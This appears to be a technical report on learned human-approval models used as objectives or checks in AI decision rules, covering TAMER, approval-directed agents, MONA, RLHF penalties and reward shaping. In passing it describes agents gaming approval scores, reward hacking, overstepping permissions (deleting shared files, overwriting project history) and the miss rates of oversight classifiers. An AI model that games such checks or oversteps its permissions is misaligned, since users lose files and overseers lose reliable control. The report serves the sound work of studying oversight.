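# Learned models of human approval as regularisers in AI decision rules

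## What an approval model is and how it enters a decision

An approval model is a learned function that predicts how favourably a person would judge an action in a given situation. Early versions came from reinforcement learning, in which a system improves its behaviour by trial and error, and they let people with no programming skill train software by giving it positive or negative feedback. AI safety researchers took up the idea because a capable system that pursues a goal single-mindedly may do things nobody wanted, and predicting disapproval before the system acts offers a way to stop it.

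A designer can make predicted approval the system's only goal, or give the system a separate goal and use predicted disapproval to limit how far it pursues that goal.

### Agents, actions and values

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its situation and chooses an action. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as an example. The situation, or state, is the room's temperature, say 65°F. The actions are to turn the heater on or off. The reward is a number the designer assigns to each result, here +1 when the room is within two degrees of a 70°F target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action, such as "heater on below 70°F, off otherwise". Many policies give each action a probability instead of picking one. The usual symbols are s for the state, a for the action, r for the reward and π for the policy, and *Deep Reinforcement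 Learning* (Bista, 2026) also uses them.

Reward alone is a poor guide to a single choice. At 65°F neither action earns anything straight away, since the room is too cold either way. Turning the heater on is still better, because it brings the room into the rewarded range sooner. The action value, Q(s,a), captures this. It is the agent's estimate of the total future reward that follows from taking action a in situation s, usually with a discount factor γ, a little below one, that makes later rewards count for less:

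Q(s,a) ≈ expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A decision rule is the formula that turns such numbers into a choice. The simplest one takes the action with the highest value:

choice = argmaxₐ Q(s,a)

where argmaxₐ means "the action a that makes the following expression largest". Whatever the agent pursues apart from anyone's approval is its own objective. The thermostat's own objective is the temperature reward, and Q contains nothing that the reward leaves out. If the reward ignores fuel bills, so does the agent.

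The notation for the approval model comes from Knox and Stone's *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009). Knox and Stone had people watch a program play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill, and press one key to approve and another to disapprove. They wrote H(s,a) for the trainer's true, hidden tendency to approve of an action and Ĥ(s,a) for the program's learned estimate of it. The program then took the action with the highest Ĥ.

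Q and Ĥ each give one number for every pair of situation and action, but they account for the future differently. Q adds up future rewards that the agent has learned to expect. Knox and Stone did not add up Ĥ over time, because a trainer who presses the approval key has already thought about where the action leads. This helps when rewards come late. In chess, the reward is typically zero until the game ends, whereas a person watching can object to a blunder at once. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) describes human feedback as rich in information but flawed, and task reward as poor in information but flawless. The reward is flawless only in the sense that it defines the task, and much of the safety interest in approval comes from cases where the reward itself is wrong.

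An agent that follows Ĥ alone makes the same choice as one that follows H if both rank the actions in the same order, even if Ĥ's values are far off. Once a designer weighs Ĥ against Q, the values matter too, because the agent has to compare differences in approval with differences in reward. The approval weight, λ, sets how much reward makes up for a 0.3 drop in approval.

A regulariser sets one term against another in this way. It is a term or condition that a designer adds to an objective to keep its optimisation from going to extremes. For example, a thermostat's designer might subtract a small penalty each time the heater switches on or off, so that the agent does not wear out the hardware to correct a fraction of a degree.

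### Approval as the whole objective

The purest use of an approval model drops the agent's own objective altogether. Paul Christiano proposed this in 2014 in an essay titled *Approval directed agents*, with two characters: Hugh, a human overseer, and Arthur, an AI agent. Arthur estimates the rating that Hugh would give each available action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating:

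choice = argmaxₐ Ĥ(s,a)

Knox and Stone's Tetris program already followed this rule, but Christiano changed which judgement the model predicts. Knox and Stone's Ĥ predicted a key press made moments after a move, whereas Christiano's model predicts what Hugh would say after, for instance, a few hours of thought, without Hugh ever having to do that thinking.

Much of Christiano's case depends on the difference between predicted and actual judgement. One Hugh can oversee many Arthurs because he does not actually rate their actions. The hypothetical Hugh can spend longer on each decision than a real person could, and can use computers, assistants and hindsight. He can also rate a chess program's choices about which lines of play to explore, rather than just its moves. A system that makes billions of such small approved decisions a second could end up much smarter than he is. Hugh can also become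 a better overseer, since one approval-directed agent can help him supervise a stronger one. This idea became part of the basis for *Iterated Amplification* (2018), Christiano's sequence of essays on improving overseer and agent together.

He also expected mistakes to do less damage. A system with a slightly wrong goal may work against its users and hide the problem, but if Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur only acts half-heartedly, and somebody notices.

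A follow-up essay, *Abstract approval-direction*, argues that an overseer needs to know only what the agent knows to judge an action, whereas judging whole futures would take wisdom that nobody has. Suppose an agent must pick one of two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. The overseer can rate the choice properly without knowing where the diamond is, as long as he or she can work out which box is more likely to contain it on the agent's evidence. The essay treats shutdown the same way. An agent that has been strongly instructed to turn off, but calculates that it would be more useful running, turns off if the operator would approve of that, and needs no special mechanism to do so. The argument depends on the overseer's access to the agent's evidence, and Christiano treats it as an open question whether people, even with AI assistants, can understand everything their systems have worked out.

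Arthur's choice also depends on how Hugh assigns ratings. Christiano imagines that Arthur sees a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and stopping has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Hugh could instead rate driving lower even when the bridge holds, or penalise needless stopping only slightly. If needless stopping earns 0.995, for example, the expected rating for stopping is just over 0.995, and Arthur stops.

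Christiano concedes that under this scheme the quality of Arthur's decisions cannot exceed "the minimum of Arthur's ability and Hugh's ability", since an action has to look good to both of them. When playing chess, for example, Arthur makes moves that Hugh would think are good, even if they are not.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the proposal into a training method and ran into the same limit. Their agent maximises its immediate reward plus an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will prove, and it looks no further ahead itself:

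choice = argmaxₐ [ r(s,a) + Ĥ(s,a) ]

The forecast must not draw on what happens afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the drawback with Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the grandmaster Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder and understood only after the game that it was brilliant. An agent whose foresight comes from human overseers would be unlikely to have learned to play it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend their method for the systems of early 2025. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) continues work on the method by replacing an exact approval signal with one built from two learned models, which estimate the probabilities of intended behaviour and of cheating.

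Knox and Stone's Tetris results are consistent with Christiano's concession. Nine people trained agents that cleared about 66 lines a game by their third game. Knox and Stone could find no earlier Tetris program that had improved as quickly. The best programs without a human teacher showed no learning for their first hundred games or more, but after thousands of games two of them reached averages of 348,895 and 586,103 lines. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent further. The experiment does not show whether the trainers or the simple linear model that stored their judgements limited the agents' performance.

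A wiser hypothetical Hugh would in principle allow better decisions, but a learned Ĥ needs examples. *Abstract approval-direction* acknowledges that somebody then has to actually do the reflection, perhaps in week-long sessions with existing AI systems. A model trained on such examples predicts what people conclude with much less time and help than the essay's ideal overseer would have.

### Approval as a check on the agent's own objective

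If the overseer's foresight caps an agent that follows approval alone, a designer can let the agent keep its own objective and use approval to hold it back. The overseer then no longer has to recognise the best action, only an unacceptable one, and that often takes less skill. A weak Go player could not have found Move 37, but could certainly object to a program that won by tampering with the clock. In its simplest form the rule becomes:

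choice = argmaxₐ [ Q(s,a) − λ × penalty(s,a) ]

where the penalty grows as predicted approval falls. At λ = 0 the agent follows its own objective, and as λ rises, approval counts for more. Subtraction is only one option. A designer can also average two policies, or forbid every action below an approval threshold, τ.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) gives a current example of the subtractive form. The agent scores each action by its own utility. A group of overseers, which may be smaller AI models or simple safety tests rather than models of human approval, scores the same actions. The penalty adds up how far each overseer's score for an action is from its score for a cautious default, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. The agent therefore takes a valuable action when the overseers score it much like the default, but passes it over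 when enough of their scores differ by enough. The differences are absolute, so rating an action far above the default adds as much to the penalty as rating it equally far below.

Knox and Stone had also combined Ĥ with an agent's own reward, in their 2010 paper, to speed up learning. They required the influence of Ĥ to fade with time or repeated visits to similar situations, so that the best behaviour under the task reward stayed the best. This makes sense when the reward is right by definition and human feedback only helps the agent learn faster. A designer who suspects the reward is wrong needs approval to keep its influence after learning ends, and to make the agent give up some reward when the two conflict.

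Keeping the agent's own objective makes it less safe, because at every step that objective still favours high-value actions that people would reject. Either arrangement also allows gaming, which is behaviour that scores well on the approval model although informed people would not approve of it. An approval-directed agent tends towards whatever Ĥ overrates most. Gaming can occur in an agent under a check if Ĥ simply misses what is wrong with something Q already favours.

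### The contrast with reinforcement learning from human feedback

Developers of chatbots use learned judgements differently again. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the agent is a language model, the situation is a user's prompt and the action is usually an entire response, so a single choice completes the task. A reward model trained on human preferences takes the place of Ĥ. In this report's notation, Lambert's version of the training objective is to maximise

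expected Ĥ(s,a) − η × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the model in training and π_ref is an earlier version of it, most often one that developers have already taught to follow instructions. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. It is zero when both models give every response the same probability, and it becomes large when the new model favours responses that the earlier one almost never produced. The number η sets the strength of the penalty and acts as a temperature. As Lambert derives, the best policy multiplies the earlier model's probability for each response by exp(Ĥ(s,a)/η) and rescales the results to sum to one. A small η concentrates the policy on the responses with the highest predicted approval, and a large one keeps it close to where it started.

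In RLHF, the learned approval model is the objective, and a penalty for moving away from an earlier model is the regulariser that restrains optimisation for approval. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) gives the main reason for the penalty, which is to keep the new model from moving too far from the range where the reward model is valid. The penalty also preserves some randomness and, in that work's writing tasks, encourages coherent, on-topic text. Lambert describes what can happen when optimisation goes too far, including repeated text, sudden changes of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in extremely wrong answers. As of 2026, a KL penalty of this kind is still the most popular regulariser in RLHF.

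A KL penalty discourages unfamiliar actions, so it penalises an excellent new answer as much as an equally improbable bad one, and it does not correct the earlier model's faults. An approval model instead scores the action itself. But it is learned, and its predictions are least reliable for unfamiliar actions, which a KL penalty discourages most.

### A running example

Suppose someone tells an agent to free disk space on a shared computer, and the agent can take one of four actions. Each action has two invented scores. Q is how well the action serves the task, in arbitrary units, and predicted approval runs from 0 to 1.

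| Action | Action value, Q(s,a) | Predicted approval, Ĥ(s,a) |
|---|---:|---:|
| A: delete a shared folder | 10 | 0.05 |
| B: delete files over a year old | 8 | 0.40 |
| C: list large files and ask | 6 | 0.95 |
| D: do nothing | 0 | 0.70 |

Deleting the shared folder frees the most space but would infuriate the people who use it. Deleting old files is safer, though some will matter to somebody. Asking first has a lower value because the owner may decide to keep some of the listed files. Doing nothing frees no space but harms nobody, so its approval is fairly high.

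An agent that pursues only its own objective takes A, which has a value of 10, while one that pursues only approval takes C, which has a predicted approval of 0.95.

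## Deciding whose judgement to predict and training the model

The approval scores in the disk-space example are made up. To get real ones, a designer must first decide what they measure. The 0.40 for deleting old files could be the chance that the computer's owner says yes when the agent asks. It could also be the share of the computer's users who still think, a month later, that deleting the files was reasonable. The two numbers may differ greatly, and Ĥ learns whichever one its training data contains.

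### What people judge, and how carefully

People can judge an action, its outcome or a whole policy. If the agent deletes the old files and nobody ever misses them, the outcome is fine, but the action may still have been reckless. Knowing the outcome gives a judge more information, but a good outcome can come from luck rather than a good decision, and by then it is too late to stop the action. Some designers also want people to judge before anyone knows the outcome, so that an agent cannot gain by influencing what the judge sees.

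*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer on someone's behalf. Simulated users rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 when the agent reported back, and again after checking the website it had worked on. For failed tasks, the average fell from 3.55 to 2.39 after the check. A language model played the users, so real people might react differently. The later rating is also flawed because it does not distinguish an agent that failed to act from one that stopped because the user had asked it to.

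People seem to examine a plan, which covers many actions at once, more closely than a single action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of requests to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Closer attention probably does not explain the whole gap, because plans also contain more to disagree with, including matters of taste.

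Anthropic also measured attention more directly in an experiment. It paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced an ordinary permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A model that predicted these clicks perfectly would approve 86% of the dangerous commands. The testers may have been less careful because they were not working on their own code, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing permission requests with an automatic check.

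Some approval requests are also too unclear to judge. Of the 290 reports of file damage in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request showed a command instead of its effect on the files. Anyone who wants to train on carefully considered judgements should therefore ask for approval less often and describe the effects of each action.

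### Whose beliefs the judgement should use

Even a careful judge may disagree with the agent about the facts. Abram Demski took this up in *Policy Alignment* (2018), a proposal that first went by the name of policy approval. Demski imagines a perfectly rational person with a probability P_H for every way the world could be, w, and a utility U_H that measures how good each one is. The agent, which has evidence e, should do whatever has the highest expected utility by the person's own beliefs:

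choice = argmaxₐ Σ_w P_H(w | the agent does a on evidence e) × U_H(w)

Value learning, the more usual proposal, keeps U_H but uses the agent's own probabilities. Suppose the agent in the disk-space example is 98% sure that the shared folder is abandoned. Deleting an abandoned folder is worth 10 to the owner, deleting one in use is worth −100, and leaving it alone is worth 0. The expected value of deletion is 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8 by the agent's probabilities, so a value learner deletes the folder. If the owner thinks that an agent with this evidence is right only 80% of the time, the expected value by the owner's probabilities is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, and Demski's agent leaves the folder alone.

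Demski argues that a person's behaviour does not reveal their probabilities and utilities separately. Someone who ignores a possibility may think it unlikely, or may not care what happens if it is true, and both lead to the same choices. The formula uses only the combination of the two, so the agent does not have to separate them. Demski's other argument concerns trust. A value learner that is confident in its plan can always override the people who oppose it, whereas Demski's agent can think a plan is good and still drop it because people would want it dropped.

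One reader objected that an agent which knows the winning lottery numbers, but has no chance to explain how, should obviously buy the ticket. Demski replied that the owner would approve of the purchase if they considered such agents reliable about lotteries, and that otherwise the agent should not buy. The same reader worried that an agent which explains its plans first can change the beliefs it is supposed to follow.

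Stuart Armstrong challenged Demski to support the criticism of value learning with a case in which Demski's agent would do something a person would not, and to say what the agent would gain. Demski suggested an agent with a planning program that its owner trusts. The owner can state a management problem but not solve it, and the agent supplies the answer. Demski conceded that people may trust the wrong program.

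Armstrong also thought that assuming a consistent utility function hid part of what makes approval attractive. People have preferences about their preferences, such as wanting to do something but not wanting to be forced to do it, and approval lets them express these even when they are inconsistent. This is a good reason to train on people's verdicts directly. Demski's formula describes an ideal verdict but includes no method for collecting one.

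### One user, a panel or a public

On a shared computer, the owner and the people who keep files there may judge the same deletion differently. How much people disagree depends on the question. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked about 200 Americans which personal data an AI assistant could pass to which tools. For yes-or-no answers, a standard deviation of 0 means everyone agrees and 0.5 means an even split. The standard deviation was 0.125 for music listening history and 0.498 for account credentials. A single model of the average person would predict nearly everyone's answer about listening history, but would be wrong for nearly half of people about credentials.

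A public's average judgement is easier to predict. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 555 Americans to rate, from 0 to 9, the appropriateness of behaviours such as crying on a bus. They asked language models to estimate the average rating for each of 555 scenarios. GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89% of the variation in the averages and were closer to them than any participant's ratings were. GPT-5 was more accurate than 97.8% of the participants.

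The comparison favours the models because they were guessing the average while the participants gave their own views, so the 89% is the better evidence. GPT-4.5 also made some large errors, such as rating reading in church 2.73 when people rated it 6.43. The models' errors were correlated, so a second language model is a weak check on the first.

A designer who uses a panel has to decide how to handle split votes. A majority verdict hides the disagreement. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) models it instead, and criticises an earlier comparison for keeping only cases with a clear majority, which excluded the more nuanced ones. The simplest way to preserve the disagreement is to predict the share of the panel that approves, so that the agent can tell from a score of 0.40 that people are divided.

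Predicting one user's judgement can also make decisions less safe. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) compares language models with smartphone users on 14,682 permission decisions. Giving a model the user's stated privacy preferences raised its agreement with that user, but following those preferences strictly could be less safe because users tend to grant too much access.

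### Labels and loss functions

Each kind of label requires its own loss function, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the labels. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss.

For button presses and ratings, the usual choice is regression with a squared error, where h is the score that the person gave:

loss = (h − Ĥ(s,a))²

It fits when the size of the label means something, as when two presses express more approval than one.

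For yes-or-no verdicts, with y = 1 for approval and y = 0 for disapproval, the logistic loss is

loss = −[y ln Ĥ(s,a) + (1 − y) ln(1 − Ĥ(s,a))]

Log loss is suitable when the designer wants a probability between 0 and 1. If 8 out of 20 people approve of deleting old files, the average loss across the 20 is lowest at Ĥ = 0.40, which is one way to read the number in the running example. Log loss also penalises confident mistakes heavily. If the person rejects an action, a prediction of 0.99 gives a loss of 4.6, compared with 0.69 for a prediction of 0.5.

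For comparisons, in which a person sees two actions and picks the better one, the Bradley-Terry model turns a difference in scores into a probability:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[Ĥ(s,a) − Ĥ(s,b)]))

loss = −ln P(the action that the person picked is preferred)

The Bradley–Terry model is suitable when people find it easier to compare two actions than to score one, and developers commonly use it for the reward models in RLHF. The score Ĥ can be any number, and only the difference between two scores affects the predicted preference. Scores of 3 and 0 give a 95% chance that the person prefers the first action, and so do scores of 103 and 100. Comparisons alone therefore cannot show whether either action is acceptable, so a designer who wants to set a threshold τ also needs some yes-or-no verdicts.

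### TAMER

Knox and Stone called their system TAMER, for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". It learns by regression. At each step the program adds up the presses since the last step to get h. If h is zero it learns nothing, because the trainer may have looked away or may have left satisfied. Otherwise it compares h with its prediction. The prediction is a weighted sum of features φ(s,a), which in Tetris describe how the board changes when a piece lands, and the program adjusts the weights w:

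w ← w + step size × (h − Ĥ(s,a)) × φ(s,a)

Disapproval lowers an action's score until another action overtakes it, so the program tries something new without any separate instruction to explore.

The method relies on trainers judging an action by where it leads. Each press then labels the action's long-term quality, so the program does not have to work out which of many earlier moves led to a distant reward. In *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) conjectured that trainers judge actions this way but had not tested it. If a trainer reacted only to immediate gains, the program would also favour immediate gains.

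Knox and Stone also suspected that trainers' standards shift, rising as the agent improves or slipping when the trainer gets bored. The same feedback then means different things at different times, so they wanted a model that could keep updating.

Delay causes another problem. In Tetris the program makes less than one move a second, so a trainer can respond to a particular move. In the car task it acts about every 150 milliseconds, and by the time the trainer presses a key it has already done something else. Knox and Stone assumed that each press was aimed at one action, and gave each recent action a credit equal to the probability that it was the target:

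credit = ∫ p(x) dx

where p(x) is the probability density of a delay of x seconds, and the integral runs from the end of the action to its start, counting back from the press. They ruled out delays under 0.2 seconds, because people cannot react that fast. For the car they treated every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. If the press comes just as an action ends, the credits are:

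| Time of action, in seconds before the press | Credit |
|---|---:|
| 0 to 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.375 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.375 |

The program then averages the features of these actions, weighted by credit, and updates as if the press had been about that average. This makes the label less precise, but the nineteen people in the study still trained cars that collected more reward over 20 attempts than two tuned versions of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, although one of these caught up after the first five attempts. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the others.

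A trained Ĥ also has to score actions that nobody has labelled, and its guesses depend on which actions it treats as similar. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested this with agents that repeatedly chose among described actions and received scores based on people's moral ratings. Each agent had a fixed measure of how similar the actions were. Agents learned faster and took fewer bad actions while learning when their measure was closer to people's. For example, an agent that treats thefts as similar should not need to try every other kind after losing points for stealing candy.

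### Delphi and its critics

Delphi is a prominent language model for predicting moral judgements. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, trained it on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, mostly from educated white Americans. On situations left out of training, it matched people's labels 92.8% of the time. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored between 60.2% and 79.5% when given no examples, though GPT-3 reached 82.8% when given some. Those models are several generations old. Delphi reached 86.9% with a thousandth of the training data, so the rest added only about six points.

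Delphi handles some changes of context correctly. It labels killing a bear acceptable if done to save a child, but not if done to please a child. It also makes odd mistakes. When Jiang and colleagues tested it on about 8,000 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property", its outputs disagreed with 1.3% of them, and with 6.07% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. It labelled eating with the left hand in India normal, although people there consider it offensive. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children as reasonable, $15,000 or $15 million as okay, and $15 billion as wasteful.

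Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, examined an earlier version of Delphi and argued that any such model is "unsafe at any accuracy". They object that Delphi's labels mix morality with other things, as when it says it is bad to drink soy milk if you have a soy allergy, and that a short description leaves out context that could change the verdict. They say the model at best mimics the people polled at the time. They also argue that averaging those people's opinions cannot replace the debate and dissent through which ethics develops, and that a system that gives verdicts prescribes behaviour whatever its makers intend.

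Some of these points matter less for an approval model. A designer who wants to know whether people would object to an action wants the model to account for health risks, and does not need a theory of ethics. The point about averages matters more, because a check that follows average opinion can allow an action that most people accept but a few have good reason to fear, and leave those few with nobody to argue with.

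Later work also gives reasons to be cautious about high agreement between models' and people's judgements. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) cites a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings and people's on 464 moral scenarios, but argues against using models as substitutes for people. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), five models broadly matched people's moral judgements of whistleblowers but attributed kinder and less hostile motives to them than people did. A model that differs from people in this way could mispredict their judgements in new cases that depend on motive.

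A designer who uses a language model as Ĥ should ask it what people would say rather than what its own moral views are. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found that models' answers to a moral questionnaire differed from those of a representative human sample, and that the differences were larger for more capable models.

### Predicting users' permissions

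Wu and colleagues used their survey to train a model that predicts whether a given user will let an assistant share a given piece of data. It combines a language model, which is given the user's earlier decisions, with a method that looks for users who decide alike. The model was right 85.1% of the time. Always predicting "allow" would have been right 69% of the time, because people allowed sharing in 5,244 of the 7,563 test decisions. Without any of the user's earlier decisions, the model's accuracy was 66.9%, below that baseline. Including the user's decisions on one to four earlier queries raised its accuracy to 77.7%.

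The test was also easier than real use. Wu and colleagues kept only the answers "always share" and "never share", and dropped those in which people made a decision but wanted the assistant to ask again next time. When the data was needed for the task, those two answers made up only about 45% of responses. Accuracy also varied widely between people, averaging 97.6% for the most predictable fifth of users and 69.7% for the least predictable fifth.

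Even a model with a perfect score would have reproduced the users' mistakes. Participants who wrongly believed that a task needed some piece of data shared it about 78% of the time.

### Calibration and base rates

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that people approve of about 80% of the actions it scores at 0.8. A model can be accurate without being calibrated. If people approve of 70% of some group of actions, a model that scores them all at 0.99 is right as often as one that scores them all at 0.70, since both predict approval every time. To check calibration, a designer sorts predictions on new cases into bands by score and compares the average score in each band with the share of actions that people approved. If the scores are too extreme, a correction fitted to those cases can make them less extreme.

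Models do seem to exaggerate people's preferences. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes tests on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Larger models agreed closely with people's overall preferences but expressed them almost without exception, while people's answers were more graded. Suppose 60% of people approve of one action and 40% approve of another, but a model predicts 0.95 and 0.05. The gap grows from 0.2 to 0.9. If the penalty is proportional to disapproval and λ stays the same, the agent would give up 4.5 times as much reward to avoid the less popular action.

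The confidence of Wu and colleagues' model helped to identify which of its predictions were reliable. Its accuracy was 94.4% on the 25.9% of decisions where it was most confident.

When bad actions are rare, even an accurate approval model can flag more good actions than bad ones. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 actions, of which 2% are bad, and the model classifies 90% of both good and bad actions correctly. It flags 18 of the 20 bad actions but also 98 of the 980 good ones, so only about 16% of the flagged actions are bad. A calibrated model would therefore give a flagged action an approval score of about 0.84, but if the designer had trained it on equal numbers of good and bad actions, the score would be 0.10. Collecting extra examples of bad behaviour helps the model recognise it, but the designer then has to correct the scores for how rare bad behaviour really is.

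Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports measured error rates for a classifier that stands in for a human approver. Its fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. If 2% of actions were bad, about 18% of its alarms would be correct. A slower second stage rechecks whatever the first one flags. Together, the two stages wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of the bad ones, though this last figure is uncertain because it is based on only 52 cases. At the same 2% rate, about 81% of their alarms would be correct. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For instance, when one user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, the classifier treated the request as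 permission to overwrite the project's history.

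## Adding predicted approval to rewards or action values

The simplest way to combine a trained Ĥ with the agent's own objective is addition. In reinforcement learning, a designer can add λĤ either to the rewards the agent learns from or to the action values it uses to choose actions. The choice matters because adding λĤ to a reward also changes how the agent values the steps that lead up to that reward.

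### Three sums and a comparison case

Knox and Stone's experiments used a version of Sarsa, a standard algorithm for learning Q. After each step it moves its estimate a little way towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of its next action:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + step size × [r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here s′ and a′ are the next situation and action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q and occasionally tries another at random.

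Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, compared four ways of bringing Ĥ into this process:

| Form | Reward in the update | Action value in the update | Rule for choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | r + λĤ | Q | highest Q |
| Q augmentation | r | Q + λĤ | highest Q + λĤ |
| Action biasing | r | Q | highest Q + λĤ |
| Control sharing | r | Q | highest Ĥ with probability p, otherwise highest Q |

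Reward shaping adds predicted approval, Ĥ, to the reward, as if approval were part of the task. Q augmentation leaves the reward unchanged but replaces Q with Q + λĤ in both learning and action selection. Action biasing uses the same sum only to select actions, so the agent still learns from the task reward alone. Control sharing keeps Ĥ separate from both the reward and Q. The agent sometimes takes the action with the highest Ĥ and otherwise ignores Ĥ.

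### The running example as a weighted sum

In the disk-space example a single choice completes the task, so reward shaping and action biasing give each action the same score, Q + λĤ:

| Action | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A: delete a shared folder | 10 | 10.2 | 10.25 | 10.5 |
| B: delete files over a year old | 8 | 9.6 | 10 | 12 |
| C: list large files and ask | 6 | 9.8 | 10.75 | 15.5 |
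| D: do nothing | 0 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 7 |

The agent deletes the shared folder at λ = 4 and asks first at λ = 5. In general, if action a has the higher value and action b the higher approval, b overtakes a when

λ > [Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)] / [Ĥ(s,b) − Ĥ(s,a)]

For C against A this break-even weight is (10 − 6) / (0.95 − 0.05), or about 4.4. The figure depends on the units of Q, so doubling every reward would double it.

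No weight λ makes the agent choose B. B beats A only when λ is above 2 / 0.35, or about 5.7, but C beats B whenever λ is above 2 / 0.55, or about 3.6.

B loses because a weighted sum trades value for approval at a fixed rate. An agent that picks C 39% of the time and A the other 61% has an average approval of 0.40, the same as B's, and an average value of 8.44, which is higher than B's 8. A weighted sum selects a compromise only if it does better than such a mixture of the extremes, so B would need a value above 8.44. But under the mixture, people with files in the shared folder would have the folder deleted 61% of the time, so a designer might well prefer B every time.

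One remedy is to make strong disapproval cost disproportionately more, for instance by squaring it:

choice = argmaxₐ [Q(s,a) − λ(1 − Ĥ(s,a))²]

The agent now chooses B for any λ between about 3.7 and 5.6. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the scores mean. If 0.40 is the share of users who approve of B, most users object to it, and the agent was right to skip it when using the plain sum.

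Under control sharing, the agent takes either A or C here. With p = 0.9, it asks first nine times out of ten, but over ten such jobs it has a 65% chance of deleting at least one shared folder. That may be acceptable in a simulator, where the aim is to show a learner some good actions, but it is a poor safeguard when one wrong action does lasting damage.

### How approval reaches earlier actions

Adding predicted approval to rewards and adding it to action values give different results once a task takes several steps. Suppose the agent must first log in, either as an administrator or as an ordinary user, and people approve equally of both. An administrator can delete the shared folder or do nothing. An ordinary user can list files and ask, or do nothing. Let λ = 10 and, to keep the sums simple, γ = 1.

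Under reward shaping, deleting the folder gives a total reward of 10 + 0.5 = 10.5, and asking gives 6 + 9.5 = 15.5. The update for each login includes the value of the action that follows it, so these totals also affect the values of the two logins. The agent logs in as an ordinary user and asks.

Under action biasing, Q contains only task reward, so the administrator login is worth 10 and the ordinary login 6. Predicted approval is the same for both, so the agent logs in as an administrator. It can then either delete the folder, which scores 10.5, or do nothing, which scores 7, so it deletes the folder.

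This weakness shrinks if people judge actions by their consequences, as Knox and Stone assumed. A person who foresees the deletion already objects to the administrator login, so Ĥ steers the agent away from it at the first step. But reward shaping then counts the same objection twice, at the login and again at the deletion.

The learning algorithm also matters. At λ = 20, an agent logged in as administrator scores best by doing nothing, which earns no task reward. Sarsa learns from the actions the agent actually takes, so the value of the administrator login falls to about zero and the agent switches to the ordinary one. Q-learning, another standard algorithm, calculates the value of each step as if the agent will next take the action with the highest Q. It would keep the value of the administrator login at 10 by counting the reward for a deletion that the agent doesn't carry out.

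A reward term also accumulates over time. Suppose that γ = 0.9, that deleting or asking ends the task, and that the agent can do nothing indefinitely. Endless inaction then collects 0.70λ at every step, for a discounted total of 7λ. This exceeds the return from every way of finishing the task when λ is above about 1.4. Subtracting 1 from all approval scores removes the incentive, because inaction then adds −0.30λ at each step. The subtraction does not affect action biasing, because it lowers every available action's score equally. A designer who puts approval in the reward therefore has to decide which level of approval adds nothing to the reward, as well as how much weight to give approval.

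### Potential-based shaping

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known case of this kind of failure. In 1998, two researchers gave a learning agent extra reward to help it ride a simulated bicycle towards a goal. The agent instead rode in a loop, collecting the extra reward again and again.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids the problem. The designer gives every situation a potential, Φ(s), which says how promising it is, and pays the agent for changes in potential:

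extra reward = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

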